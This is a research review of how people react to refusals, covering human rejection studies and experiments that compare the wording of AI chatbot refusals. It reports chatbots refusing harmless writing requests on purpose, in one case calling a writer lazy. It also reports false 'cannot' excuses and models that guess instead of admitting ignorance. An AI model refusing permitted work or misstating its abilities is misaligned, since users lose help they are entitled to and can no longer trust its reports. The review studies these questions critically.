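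Finally, 426 people watched a video in which Taylor's flatmate explains that they have already found another place to live. An opening "I'm sorry" made no difference to how hurt viewers thought Taylor would feel. The apology made viewers think that Taylor would feel more pressure to express forgiveness (*d* = 0.41), but not that Taylor would be more likely to feel it. It also made the rejection seem less sincere to them (*d* = 0.54).

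In the laboratory, "I'm sorry" came between two very blunt sentences of rejection and may have sounded like mockery. In the video, the flatmate gave a factual reason, and the apology did not increase the expected hurt. This fits the idea that an apology is most irritating when it comes without a reason, but the two set-ups differ in too many ways to establish that. Freedman and colleagues offer another explanation, that apologies help after accidents but backfire after deliberate acts, and a rejection looks deliberate. If they are right, "Sorry, I can't open this file type" is safer than "Sorry, I won't discuss that", and chatbots may lose little by apologising less than they used to.

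### Declining to answer a question

The woman in the mayoral conversation asks for an admission, so research on people who withhold information fits her case better than research on dates and flats. *Hiding personal information reveals the worst*, by John, Barasz and Norton, reports seven experiments. Observers think badly of people who choose not to reveal something, mainly because they trust them less, and the people hiding the information do not foresee this.

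In one especially severe test, reported by PBS, participants acting as employers chose between a job candidate who admitted to having received an F, the lowest possible grade, and one who did not answer the question. The silent candidate could not have done worse, yet 89% of participants chose the one who admitted the F. They assumed that both had probably failed, and they considered the silent candidate less trustworthy.

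This supports the worry that the woman will take the chatbot's silence for a confession. Wording may also matter, because the harsh judgements appeared when people had a choice about hiding information. "I don't give anyone my own view on abortion" may attract less suspicion than "I'd rather not discuss that", because it presents the silence as a standing rule rather than a preference, if the rule exists. However, John and colleagues asked about personal facts such as grades, and a user may not think a chatbot has an embarrassing past to conceal.

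A person can also deflect an awkward question by answering it with another question. *The economic and interpersonal consequences of deflecting direct questions* (Bitterly and Schweitzer, 2020) reports eight experiments comparing deflection with honest answers, lies and open refusals such as "I would rather not answer that question", which is nearly the same as version A's sentence. Deflection spared people the disadvantages of revealing the information and did less harm to trust and liking than an open refusal. In Wharton Executive Education's *The Art of Deflection* (2020), Schweitzer recommends preparing such replies in advance and also suggests jokes. For example, a person whose friend asks about their salary might reply, "Will that impact who pays for coffee?"

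These results count against openness, since people who openly declined did worse than people who deflected. But deflection works by drawing attention away from the missing answer. In a 2017 poster, Bitterly and Schweitzer explain that it exploits the norm that a direct question deserves an answer, so a person whose question is met with another question feels obliged to reply. A chatbot that deflected to avoid a subject would be hiding its refusal, which Claude should not do under Anthropic's constitution. Redirection is open, because the chatbot declines before offering something else. Deflection is also a poor way to end a dispute. If the chatbot asked the woman what made her doubt the recount, it might seem friendly and curious, but it would be inviting her to continue on the subject it wanted to leave.

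### Excuses and justifications

Researchers who study fairness at work have examined the effects of managers explaining unwelcome decisions. They distinguish an excuse, which denies responsibility ("it was out of my hands"), from a justification, which accepts responsibility and defends the choice ("I chose this, for this reason"). *To justify or excuse?* (Shaw, Wild and Colquitt, 2003), a meta-analysis that pooled results from 54 independent samples, found that explanations strongly affected how fair people thought a decision was and whether they cooperated, retaliated or withdrew.

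Excuses generally worked better than justifications, but only if people could believe them, according to a report on the findings in the trade publication PLANSPONSOR. The analysis rests on the theory that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what might have happened. If a manager says that head office cut the budget, the implication is that the employee could not have got the rise. A manager who says that the money was better spent elsewhere admits that the rise was possible and asks the employee to accept the manager's priorities as well as the loss.

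The quality of the explanation matters in customer service too. *Explanations*, a study of how firms respond after a service failure, found that customers were more satisfied with apologies and excuses than with justifications, but only when they thought the explanation was good. Apologies helped here but not in Freedman and colleagues' experiments. That would make sense if apologies suit accidents better than choices, since most service failures, unlike refusals, are accidental.

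Li and colleagues found that chatbots gave various reasons for refusing, including capacity, ethics and policy. Reasons based on capacity are excuses, and those based on ethics are justifications. Policy doesn't fit neatly into either category, because "My guidelines don't allow it" excuses the model but not its developer, and many users will see no difference between the two.

The better results for excuses give a chatbot reason to mention a real constraint when there is one, but not to plead inability whenever it can. If a chatbot tells a user that it cannot write a story about a robbery and then writes one when the user rewords the request, the user learns that "cannot" was false. That excuse is no longer believable, and the next one may not be either, even if it is true. When a chatbot declines because someone could get hurt, its honest explanation is a justification, so it lacks the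 advantage of an excuse.

The workplace results also concern decisions that people usually cannot reverse by arguing. An employee who hears that the budget is gone may complain, but is unlikely to send five new versions of the request within a minute. The retaliation, withdrawal and cooperation in these studies occurred among people who would go on working together. Explanations may have less effect on a user who plans to leave as soon as the chatbot complies or the attempt fails.

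### Wording a disagreement

Version B contains a disagreement as well as a refusal, and how people disagree can affect how willing the other side is to listen. Michael Yeomans and colleagues studied this in *Conversational receptiveness* (2020). They collected replies to opposing political opinions, had people rate how receptive each reply seemed, and trained a program to detect the wording that went with high ratings. Receptive writers acknowledged the other view ("I understand that..."), pointed out areas of agreement, hedged their claims and phrased things positively. Negations and explanatory words such as "because" and "therefore" made a reply seem less receptive.

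The wording also mattered outside the rating task. When government executives discussed a contentious policy, people who disagreed with them saw those who used more receptive language as better teammates and advisers. The executives' ratings of their own receptiveness did not predict this. On Wikipedia, disputes between editors that began with more receptive language tended to end with less conflict. Only the last study tested a change in wording directly. Writers who followed a "receptiveness recipe" based on the program seemed more persuasive and more desirable as future partners.

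Version B opens badly by these criteria, since it starts with a negation and then uses "because": "I don't agree that anyone rigged the count, because a hand recount of every ballot gave the same result." A more receptive chatbot might write, "I can see why a disputed count would worry people in town. I think the result was right. A hand recount of every ballot came out the same." This reply gives the same reason, but it acknowledges the worry first and sounds less argumentative.

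Hedging is harder to justify. "The count was probably fair" would misstate a firm conclusion for the sake of politeness, and it might encourage her to press on. Yeomans and colleagues also treated willingness to talk again as a success, whereas a chatbot closing a topic succeeds if the woman drops that topic but is still happy to ask about others. Acknowledging her concern serves both aims, but praising her argument might keep her arguing.

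### The case for the broken record

Nearly everything so far favours saying more than a bare no. Assertiveness training, which teaches people to stand up for themselves and became popular in the 1970s, advises the opposite in some situations. In *When I Say No, I Feel Guilty* (1975), the psychologist Manuel J. Smith taught a technique he named the "broken record", in which the speaker calmly repeats what they want and doesn't follow the other person into side issues. Smith's list of assertive rights includes the right to offer no reasons or excuses for one's behaviour.

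There is a good argument for refusing without giving a reason. The other person can attack a reason, and a practised salesperson has an answer ready for each one. If a householder says that a set of encyclopaedias costs too much, the seller offers monthly payments. "I'm not interested" gives the seller no specific objection to answer. Davidson's work on revised invitations and offers supports the first half of this reasoning, since speakers do use what they learn from a rejection to improve their next attempt.

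Many of Smith's examples concern commerce, such as returning faulty goods or resisting a hard sell, where the speaker owes little beyond courtesy to someone who is paid to wear them down. Even there, the speaker in his dialogues often acknowledges the other person ("I understand, but...") before repeating the point. Smith also taught other skills, including how to work out a compromise when self-respect is not at stake. The repetition technique was for people who give in out of guilt, and by that measure it succeeds if they hold firm, even if the salesperson thinks badly of them.

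There is little evidence for the method. Smith illustrated it with dialogues and cases from his practice, which cannot show that repetition works better than a short explanation. Trials of assertiveness training that teach several skills together do not settle the question either, because any benefit could come from the other skills.

Telari and colleagues came close to testing repeated refusals in their second study, where they gave the rejecting partners a script for people who would not accept the no. If asked for an explanation, the partners were first to say "I don't want to talk about it" and that they didn't feel like chatting any more. If the person kept insisting, they were to begin with "As I told you" and send the person to the experimenter. But nobody tried to keep the conversation going, so the study did not properly test the later lines. Many participants took the matter to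 the experimenter instead.

The script is still instructive because it shows how a speaker can maintain a boundary without repeating a sentence word for word. "As I told you" shows that the speaker heard the question and has already answered it, and the experimenter's name gives the person someone else to ask. The later replies in version B similarly keep the part of Smith's advice that protects the boundary, which is refusing to reopen the argument, but the woman still gets one reason at the start.

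The case for repeating a refusal is strongest when a user is plainly testing a safeguard, since every extra detail about why the system refused could help with the next attempt. It is weakest when a user sincerely asks something for the first time. A householder has good reason to treat a doorstep sales pitch as a contest, but a chatbot has no such reason to treat a user's first message that way.

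### What carries over to a chatbot

Machines can hurt people by excluding them, at least in one simple setting. In the online game Cyberball, two other players throw a ball back and forth with a participant, then stop including them. Zadro, Williams and Richardson, in *How low can you go?* (2004), convinced participants that a computer controlled the other players. Exclusion lowered their sense of belonging, control, self-esteem and meaningful existence about as much as when they thought people controlled the players. In a second experiment, learning that the other players were following a script made little difference to participants.

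That counts against the prediction that people will mind a refusal less if it comes from an "automated filter", but does not refute it, because nobody in Cyberball asks for anything or receives a reply. The other players withhold the ball, whereas even a curt chatbot answers the message. The closest equivalent in chat software would be a system that stopped responding.

Rudert and colleagues also used the game to test whether brief inclusion repairs the harm. After 20 throws without the ball, some students received three of the last ten. Immediately afterwards, they reported that their needs were better satisfied than did students who had been ignored throughout (*d* = 0.64, and 0.95 in a repeat). This difference disappeared within a few minutes. The researchers also measured hostility in the repeat and found that the three throws had not reduced it. A chatbot that declines to discuss one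 topic and then helps readily with another may likewise make the user feel better briefly without removing their resentment.

How well the other findings apply to an AI system depends on what the user wanted. Someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet wants a task done rather than social acceptance, so a refusal is more like a service failure than a rejected invitation, and the research on excuses is the better guide. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot every evening may well feel rejected when it ends the conversation, so the studies of ghosting are more relevant. For a user who wants the system's opinion, the research on unanswered questions is the closest match.

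Some good advice for people would have a chatbot say something false. In an article for Purdue University's news service, Neubert quotes Williams, one of the psychologists behind Cyberball, advising people tempted to use the silent treatment to say instead, "I can't talk to you right now, but we will talk tomorrow." A chatbot that will not reconsider tomorrow should not make that promise, but it can honestly say what it will still discuss now.

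A chatbot that declines the same request from everybody can also truthfully tell the user that it has not singled them out, a reassurance few people can offer. Taylor could feel hurt because five colleagues had lunch together and did not want a sixth. None of these experiments tested whether such a reassurance helps, or measured the effect of hearing the same refusal for the third time.

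## Experiments that vary the wording of a single AI refusal

Researchers can study how people react to a refusal from an AI system by showing them different refusals of the same request and asking for ratings. This is more direct than inferring their reactions from studies of refusals involving dates and flats. Only a few teams have done it, and the replies they compared often differed in how much help they gave as well as in wording.

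### Brief, factual, diverting and opinionated denials

Wester and colleagues published one of the earliest comparisons, *As an AI language model, I cannot*, in May 2024. They ran two studies, one on requests a language model could not meet for technical reasons and one on requests that policy ruled out. Participants rated four styles of denial: brief (with no reason given), factual, diverting and opinionated.

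In *Beyond Compliance*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2026) later adapted the instructions for the last three styles, which gives an idea of how they differ. Their factual denial explains that an AI lacks the abilities a human would bring to the task. Their opinionated denial explains why it is inappropriate to ask an AI for this and what the user misses by asking. Their diverting denial suggests three things to do instead.

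Participants in the 2024 studies found the brief denials significantly more frustrating, and less useful, appropriate and relevant. The low relevance score makes sense because "I can't help with that" could answer any request and doesn't show that the system understood this one. Participants generally appreciated the diverting denials. Li and colleagues report that participants preferred informative or redirecting replies to brief ones.

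The opinionated style is the closest of the four to a statement of disagreement, but Wester and colleagues single out the brief and diverting styles when they summarise their results, and make no general claim about the opinionated one. The opinionated style also resembles version B of the mayoral conversation less than its name suggests. "It's inappropriate to ask an AI for this" is an opinion about the user's conduct, which makes it a mild moralising refusal, whereas "I don't agree that anyone rigged the count" is an opinion about an election. Someone could resent the first and accept the second, so even a poor score for opinionated denials would have been weak evidence against version B.

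These early studies looked at models from the GPT-4 generation, when users often met the stock phrase in the title. Current models can do many things that GPT-4 could not, so users today may be quicker to doubt a denial based on technical limits. The ranking of the styles may well have held up better than the exact ratings, since a brief denial is no more informative now than it was then.

### Five replies to the same question

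Zheng and colleagues ran a much more detailed experiment with 480 people in the United States. Each participant dealt with four chatbots, one for each of four kinds of risk: dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. For each chatbot, participants picked two of five topics, then read a prepared question on each topic and a motive to imagine, one innocent and one malicious. A participant might read "How do vaccines work?" as a medical student with an assignment, or as someone writing a speech that falsely calls vaccines harmful.

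GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the replies in advance. For some participants, the chatbots fully answered the innocent questions and refused the malicious ones, and for the others they did the reverse. Each participant saw four full answers and four refusals, one bare, one explained, one redirecting and one partially compliant. The replies received 3,840 ratings in all, including 480 for each kind of refusal.

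The researchers estimated the average rating of a full answer and how far each refusal's rating differed from it. Each refusal score below is the sum of that average and the difference. All scales run from 1 to 7, and lower scores are better for frustration and disturbance.

| | Full answer | Partial compliance | Explained refusal | Redirection | Bare refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 5.38 | 3.96 | 2.30 | 2.59 | 1.70 |
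| Satisfaction | 5.52 | 4.11 | 2.84 | 2.78 | 2.07 |
| Willingness to use again | 5.49 | 4.28 | 3.30 | 3.24 | 2.51 |
| Ethical appropriateness | 5.96 | 5.34 | 4.51 | 4.25 | 3.60 |
| Transparency | 5.35 | 4.41 | 4.25 | 3.58 | 2.72 |
| Frustration | 2.30 | 3.41 | 4.61 | 4.57 | 5.15 |
| Disturbance | 1.88 | 2.14 | 3.08 | 2.98 | 3.46 |

The bare refusal came last on every measure, which supports the prediction that people will rate a bare refusal worse than an explained one. But the explanation only slightly improved how people felt. Compared with a full answer, a bare refusal raised frustration by 2.85 points and an explained refusal raised it by 2.31, so the explanation removed about a fifth of the added frustration. It also removed about a quarter of the added disturbance, the feeling of being bothered or hurt. Explanations improved people's opinion of the reply more, closing almost 60% of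 the gap between a bare refusal and a full answer in transparency and nearly 40% of the gap in ethical appropriateness.

Partial compliance did far better than the other refusals. Zheng and colleagues report that it reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a bare refusal. That figure compares how much each response worsened perceptions relative to a full answer. Partial compliance added 1.11 points of frustration, 61% less than the 2.85 points added by a bare refusal. The frustration score itself was only about a third lower, at 3.41 compared with 5.15.

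This result also should not be attributed to wording, because a partially compliant reply contains general information on the subject and the other refusals contain little or none. When asked how far the chatbot had complied, participants rated partial compliance 1.34 points below a full answer, an explained refusal 3.39 points below, and a bare refusal 4.18 points below. Many of them may have seen partial compliance as an answer with little detail rather than as a refusal.

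People also rated a partially compliant reply, which contained no hint of a refusal, as slightly more transparent than a reply that openly declined and gave its reason. They were judging how open the chatbot seemed, and a reader who doesn't know the subject can't tell what a smooth answer leaves out. The ratings therefore don't settle whether partial compliance is honest, a question that developers' written rules address. Zheng and colleagues did not test a version in which the chatbot mentions the omission. That version might keep most of partial compliance's advantage, because the reader would still get the general information, or lose much of it by drawing attention to the gap.

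The choice of questions probably made refusals look worse than they would with other questions. The researchers wanted questions that sounded neutral without a stated motive, so participants saw chatbots decline to list the benefits of a balanced diet or to share some classic jokes. Many people would take a bare refusal of such a question for a software fault. Participants also saw the same chatbot answer another question in full just before or after, which would have made the refusal stand out more. They might have judged a bare "I can't answer that" much less harshly if the question had been how to make a nerve agent.

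### How much the motive mattered

A person's imagined motive had little effect on the ratings. It accounted for 0.04% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found the reply, while the type of reply accounted for about 22%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that developers should put more effort into writing thoughtful refusals and less into detecting intent.

They also stress that people's reactions depended mainly on whether the reply matched their expectations, which accounted for 73% of the variation in satisfaction. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants rated both the match and their satisfaction on the same questionnaire, and anyone pleased with a reply would tend to rate both highly.

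The average effect of motive was tiny partly because motive shifted ratings of full answers and bare refusals in opposite directions. A malicious motive made people judge a full answer about 0.3 points less appropriate and a bare refusal about 1.1 points more appropriate. The drop for full answers was much smaller than one might hope.

A bare refusal frustrated innocent participants more than malicious ones, according to the combined estimates from Zheng and colleagues' statistical model, although they write that people with malicious motives reacted more negatively to being refused. In the model, a malicious motive lowered frustration by 0.34 in general but raised it by 0.54 when the chatbot gave a bare refusal, a net rise of 0.20. An innocent participant who received a bare refusal had a separate rise of 0.69, because the chatbot had refused someone it should have helped, and so ended up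 about half a point more frustrated than a malicious one. With partial compliance, the two groups were almost equally frustrated.

A bare refusal irritates users most when the system has misjudged an innocent request, and partial compliance largely removes the extra irritation. The system usually can't verify a user's motive, so a reply that works tolerably well either way is appealing. But the participants were only playing a role, and the researchers could not check how seriously they took it. Someone who imagines planning an identity theft for a minute or so loses nothing when the chatbot refuses, whereas a real thief might get angry or try another chatbot.

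### Which refusals models write and reward models favour

If people prefer partial compliance, chatbots might have learned it from human feedback. To check, Zheng and colleagues sent questions to nine models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several open-weight models. They used their own innocent-looking questions and 440 queries from another test set, CASE-Bench, that sound harmful but become harmless in the right context. Each model received every question in three versions, with no motive, an innocent motive or a malicious motive.

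The models used partial compliance less often than the other kinds of refusal, and least often when the user's motive was malicious. The GPT-4 models gave the most bare refusals, Claude tended to redirect, and OLMo 2, a model from the research institute Ai2, was the most cautious overall. Most of the models often answered an innocent-looking question when the stated reason was benign but refused it when the reason was malicious. All nine models are now old, so chatbots may respond differently today than these did in early 2025.

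The researchers then had five reward models score the five kinds of reply and used GPT-4o as a sixth judge, with a scale from -3 to 3. On the researchers' own questions, most of the judges favoured full answers and partial compliance when the motive was innocent, but bare and explained refusals when it was malicious. Across the two sets of questions, partial compliance was often the lowest-scoring refusal. Several judges ranked the bare refusal first in malicious cases, but on the harmful-sounding queries, two of the reward models ranked a full answer first whatever the motive.

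Zheng and colleagues argue that such scores partly explain why models rarely choose partial compliance. This is plausible, but the experiment did not trace any of the nine models' habits to a particular reward model, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic need not train with the publicly available ones. A low score may also be reasonable. Reward models are trained on people's comparisons of replies, and a deliberately vague answer looks like a worse attempt when it appears beside a complete one. An evaluator who knows that the user wants to forge identity papers also has good reason to prefer a plain refusal to a vague answer, even if the user would not.

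Participants rated full answers highest for satisfaction and appropriateness even when the request was malicious. A developer who trained a chatbot on those ratings alone would teach it to stop refusing. The disagreement between users and reward models therefore doesn't by itself show which of them a developer should follow.

### A robot that answers too harshly or too mildly

Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) separate the question of when a robot should reject a command from the question of how it should do so. In *Tact in Noncompliance*, Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) tested an answer to the second question. They predicted that people would think best of refusals that threaten the requester's face in proportion to how wrong the request is, with a rebuke for a serious wrong and a gentle hint for a minor one.

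Fifty-eight people in the United States watched videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot, teaching two students the game Battleship. When one student leaves to take a phone call, the other asks the robot either to give a hint about how to win or to check the absent student's wallet for money. The robot replies either mildly or harshly. The mild reply to the wallet request is "Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?" The harsh reply is "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!" Every participant watched all four combinations of request and reply and rated the harshness of each reply on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 meant just right.

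| Request | Mild question | Rebuke |
|---|---|---|
| A hint about the game | About right (weak evidence) | Too harsh (overwhelming evidence) |
| A look in the wallet | Not harsh enough (weak evidence) | About right (weak evidence) |

The results match the pattern Jackson and colleagues predicted, but the evidence is strong for only one of the four. They measured this strength with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two rival hypotheses. A value near 1 favours neither. The factor for the misplaced rebuke was about 88,850, and the other three were below 3. That rebuke was also the only reply that clearly made people like the robot less. An overly gentle answer to the student who wanted to look in the wallet did the robot no measurable harm, so the researchers advise designers to err on the side of mildness.

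The researchers had also expected the rebuke to make viewers think worse of the request, but it did not. Viewers judged how wrong each request was, and whether it was acceptable for the robot to comply, from the request alone. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that moralising refusals improve people's morals, although one short video is a weak test of this.

Jackson and colleagues offer an argument for giving a moral reason even when a practical one is available. If the robot said the wallet was too far away, it would imply that it would have looked had the wallet been closer. Research on unwelcome decisions at work generally favours excuses over justifications, but here even a true excuse could mislead. A chatbot that declines to write a cruel joke by saying it "can't generate that format" likewise implies that it would write the joke if it could. It can avoid implying approval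 without scolding anyone, for example by saying "I don't write jokes about people's disabilities."

Neither of the robot's replies contains a plain refusal. The mild one is a question, and the student could answer "Yes, I'm sure." A third version that said "I won't look in her wallet" would have been useful, since it is firm and criticises nobody. The participants were also watching someone else get told off, which can be satisfying when that person has just tried to look through a friend's wallet. The student might have rated the rebuke very differently.

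The result may also depend on the social setting. Participants saw the student and the robot as near equals, with the student having slightly more authority. A customer paying for a chatbot may expect more deference than a student learning a board game from a robot, and could find even the mild question impertinent.

### When being refused might help

Qin and colleagues started from the idea that the interruption caused by a refusal could be useful, whereas the discussion so far has treated the least irritating refusal as the best. Some creative writers worry about relying too much on AI, and softer measures such as warnings are easy to ignore. A refusal stops the work and might make writers consider whether they want AI to do that part.

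In mid-2025, 22 writers aged 20 to 33 took part in the experiment. Each brought three ordinary requests from their own unfinished work, one each for planning, turning ideas into text and reviewing a draft. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, first answered them normally. Then it refused them at least 18 times in all, in sessions that generally lasted two to three hours. In some refusals it asked about the writer's motive before declining. In others it declined immediately in one of five tones: standard, humorous, romantic, inspirational or criticising. In the criticising tone, it told one writer that it was not there to "spoon-feed your narrative laziness." Every refusal contained an opinionated explanation, a factual explanation and three suggested activities away from the AI.

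Some writers did reconsider. One had been ready to tidy up whatever the AI produced, but decided to look for other people's experiences first to make the writing more realistic. Another, who had wanted new ideas from the chatbot, chose to think further about existing material. Writers were more willing to accept a refusal of creative work, such as inventing a plot, than of technical work, such as looking up a fact or correcting grammar. One thought looking up information was something an ordinary search engine could do. Writers who valued self-reliance expected to grow more by doing the creative tasks themselves.

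Timing also mattered, but the writers disagreed about the best moment for a refusal. One preferred no refusals at the beginning, when ideas are unclear and a writer might give up. Another disliked being refused when the idea was already clear, because it only interrupted the pleasure of writing. They also disagreed about an opening question on motive. Some thought it would help a writer understand why they were turning to AI, while one pointed out that a writer may have no motive they can put into words.

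Writers' reactions to the opinionated explanation depended on how they thought of the AI. Those who wanted a tool preferred the factual explanation and heard the opinionated one as "scolding". Those who wanted a sympathetic collaborator could hear it as "caring", because it concerned the practice of writing and not their character, but they objected when the chatbot called them lazy. A few enjoyed even that, and said that a challenge to their ability made them want to prove the chatbot wrong. One writer would not be in the mood to consider the content of a refusal if its tone was wrong.

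The factual explanations could contradict the chatbot's own behavior. The chatbot told a writer that an AI lacks the human experience needed to build a meaningful story outline, shortly after it had answered the same request. A language model has not lived a human life, but this one could clearly produce an outline. Some writers still found this kind of explanation more objective or more humble than the opinionated one. They knew they were taking part in a study, which may have made them more forgiving of an unconvincing excuse than people who lose an afternoon's work because of one.

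Qin and colleagues count a refusal as accepted if the writer was willing to reflect on it instead of ignoring it or switching to another AI system. They did not check whether any of the writers later visited the suggested café or wrote a better story, and they did not compare refusals with a gentler interruption, such as an AI that asks a question and then helps. The study therefore gives good reasons to let writers choose a mode in which the AI may refuse requests. It gives much less support to refusing harmless requests from people who have not chosen this, since the writers differed so much in when, why and how they would put up with refusals.

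### Rating a refusal without answering back

In most of these experiments, people rated replies to requests that were not their own. Zheng and colleagues gave participants both the question and the motive for asking it, and Jackson and colleagues had participants watch a student make the request. These participants did not need the answer, so they lost nothing when the system withheld it. Their ratings may be reliable on whether a reply is rude, but less reliable on how much it would bother someone with a deadline.

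The ratings were also quick. Participants in the experiment with 480 people answered ten questions about each of eight replies, and the whole study took them 15 minutes on average. They had time to form a first impression, but their ratings are unlikely to reflect a reason that seems fair only after some thought, or a slight that still bothers them the next day.

Participants also couldn't reply to the refusals they rated, which is a particular problem for judging partial compliance. Suppose someone asks how to recover deleted messages from a phone, and the chatbot answers vaguely that backups and specialised software can sometimes help. In the experiment, the exchange stops there and the reply gets a fairly good score. In a real conversation, the user would probably ask which software. The chatbot would then have to name it, decline openly or be vague again, and a user who recognises a second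 vague answer as evasion may feel worse than one who was plainly refused at the start. Even the writers, who could answer the chatbot's question about their motive, got a refusal whatever they wrote.

These experiments cover only two of the four tests of failure: how people feel and what they think of the system. They can't show whether people would reword the request, give up or become abusive, or whether the system would hold its boundary. Answering those questions requires studies in which the system refuses repeatedly within a session, as in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*.

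Unlike any of these participants, the woman who asks about the mayoral election wants the chatbot to admit something, so she would consider agreement a full answer. A partially compliant reply could explain how recounts work in general without saying whether this one was sound. It might score well on a first reading, but her third message is a yes-or-no question, and general information would look like evasion. For her, an explained refusal or a statement of disagreement is a more realistic comparison with version A than partial compliance is.

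### Where the results conflict

In all the studies, a bare refusal made a poor impression. How much a reason improved it varied, probably because the studies used different reasons. In the instructions for the 480-person experiment, the sample explained refusal said that the information could enable harmful activities. That explanation also implies that someone who innocently asked how vaccines work might intend harm. A reason that doesn't imply suspicion, such as a file type the system can't read, might reduce frustration more. The writers wanted explanations too, and one said of being refused, "I need a reasonable reason." But they accepted or rejected an explanation depending on whether they shared the beliefs behind it.

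None of these experiments isolates the effect of giving a reason. An explained refusal is also longer than a bare one and shows more effort. GPT-4o had instructions to word every reply afresh, so apologies and other courtesies could vary along with the explanation. A stricter test would compare a refusal that gives a real reason with one of equal length that explains nothing.

Results for redirection are more mixed. Participants in the 2024 studies generally appreciated it, but in the later experiment it did about as well as an explained refusal. People found it slightly more helpful (2.59 against 2.30) but considerably less transparent (3.58 against 4.25). Zheng and colleagues adapted the style from Wester and colleagues, so the difference in results may come from what the replies offered. Zheng and colleagues' example only promised "general resources" on a safer subject, whereas the writers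 wanted alternatives they had not thought of, with enough detail to act on. The writers also wanted an explanation alongside the alternatives, as in version B, but none of the studies compared that combination with each part alone.

The studies conflict most over tone. Viewers of the robot videos disliked a rebuke for a minor fault, while a few of the writers welcomed much ruder treatment. Warmth isn't always safer, because writers who wanted a tool thought encouragement unnecessary. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, found a similar trade-off in chatbots that give people feedback on their habits. Polite feedback provoked less resistance, but people found it dull. Dullness is a drawback in a chatbot meant to motivate someone to exercise, but it matters much less in a refusal, which only has to be clear and leave the person willing to ask for something else. A first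 message rarely shows which tone a user would like, and the robot experiment suggests that a needless rebuke is the worse mistake.

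## Experiments on repeated refusals and persistent users

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues gave some participants four refusals in one sitting and measured how satisfied they were. Most studies that record what people do after a refusal are about people who abuse a chatbot, and the most informative of these used a system much simpler than today's.

### Up to four refusals in one sitting

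In February 2026, Nahar and colleagues showed 599 adults in the United States 18 general questions on subjects such as health, law and physics, each with an AI system's reply. One group saw no refusals, two groups saw two refusals, and two groups saw four. Of the two groups that saw the same number of refusals, one got a reason with every refusal and the other got no reasons. In every group, half of the remaining replies were true and half were false. The researchers prepared all the replies in advance with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

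The bare refusal read "I'm unable to answer that question", sometimes with "I am" in place of "I'm". An explained refusal added that the system had found either too little relevant information or conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5.

| Average satisfaction with refusals | Two refusals in 18 replies | Four refusals in 18 replies |
|---|---|---|
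| Without a reason | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| With a reason | 1.91 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason for a refusal clearly improved satisfaction when refusals were rare. When they were frequent, the improvement was much smaller and not statistically significant. Refusals without a reason were no less satisfying when refusals were frequent than when they were rare.

Ratings of bare refusals did not fall with repetition, but this is weak evidence that people found them no more irritating, because 1.23 is already close to the bottom of the scale. Someone who gave the first bare refusal a 1 could not rate the fourth any lower, however irritating it had become.

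The lost benefit of explaining also has more than one possible cause. People who saw two refusals read each of the two reasons once, while people who saw four read each reason twice. Those who saw four may have grown tired of refusals or noticed that the reasons were stock phrases. A developer could fix the stock phrases by writing reasons that fit the question, but could prevent the tiredness only by refusing less. In a final questionnaire, people who had received reasons thought less badly of AI refusals in general, and Nahar and colleagues found no sign that this depended on how many refusals they had seen. The reasons may therefore have helped somewhat even in the group that saw four.

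Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than true ones on a five-point scale. False answers were only about 0.75 points less satisfying than true ones, while refusals scored almost two points below answers in general. Nahar and colleagues warn that a chatbot trained on such preferences may learn to guess when it should admit ignorance. Such a chatbot would probably be more inclined to guess in the mayoral conversation, because the false answer is also the one the woman wants to hear.

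Despite this dissatisfaction, the five groups did not differ detectably in their overall ratings of the system, which combined 13 items on qualities such as competence, friendliness and trustworthiness. Refusing also did not make people think the system's other answers were more accurate. They were right, because half of those answers were false in every group.

### People who want a definite answer

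Nahar and colleagues also measured need for cognitive closure, a person's preference for definite knowledge over uncertainty. Participants said how well six statements, such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain," described them. The researchers expected people with a high need for closure to dislike refusals more than others did, since a refusal leaves the question open.

The gap in satisfaction between single answers and single refusals was nearly the same for people with a high need for closure (1.93 points) and people with a low one (1.96). When judging the system as a whole, however, people with a high need for closure rated the system that never refused 0.41 points above the systems that did, while the others showed no significant preference. The high-need group also distinguished less sharply between true and false answers. The users who most dislike refusals may therefore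 be slightly easier to mislead with guesses.

It isn't obvious which version of the mayoral conversation would suit a person with a high need for closure. Only version B gives a definite answer, but such people also tend to hold on to a conclusion once they have reached it, and the woman has already reached hers.

The experiment did not test her kind of persistence. Each refusal was to a different question, and the reason given was always a lack of clear information. The researchers avoided polarising subjects such as politics, and participants could not reword a question, object or ask again. The woman gets her third refusal to the same question as the first two, so she has more reason than the participants to think that the chatbot is ignoring her.

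### What abusive users did next

A field study from 2020 recorded what people said after a refusal, and its bare refusal was almost the same as version A's. *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents' Response Strategies against Offensive Users* (Li, Soylu and Manning, 2021) used a chatbot that the researchers' university had entered for the Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition. People with an Alexa device could say "let's chat" and reach one of the competing chatbots without choosing which.

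When a user made an offensive remark, the chatbot picked one strategy and used it for the rest of the conversation, choosing among several scripted wordings of it. The researchers then counted the conversations in which the user was offensive again. The table gives the results for five strategies, each based on more than 1,700 conversations.

| Strategy | Example of the wording | Users who offended again |
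|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | "I'd rather not talk about that." | 91.8% |
| Asking why | "Why did you say that?" | 95.2% |
| Avoidance and a new topic | The avoidance sentence, then "So, who's your favorite musician?" | 46.6% |
| Criticism and a new topic | "I don't think we should be talking about that", then the same question | 47.1% |
| Sympathy and a new topic | "If I could talk about it I would, but I really can't", then the same question | 43.2% |

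Adding a new topic to the avoidance sentence halved the rate at which users offended again. Users who still offended after being given a new topic took about seven turns to do so, compared with one turn after avoidance alone. Among users who did not offend again, the few who heard only the avoidance sentence mostly left at once, while those given a new topic stayed for another 13 or 14 turns. The lower rate is more impressive because users given a new topic had far more opportunity to offend.

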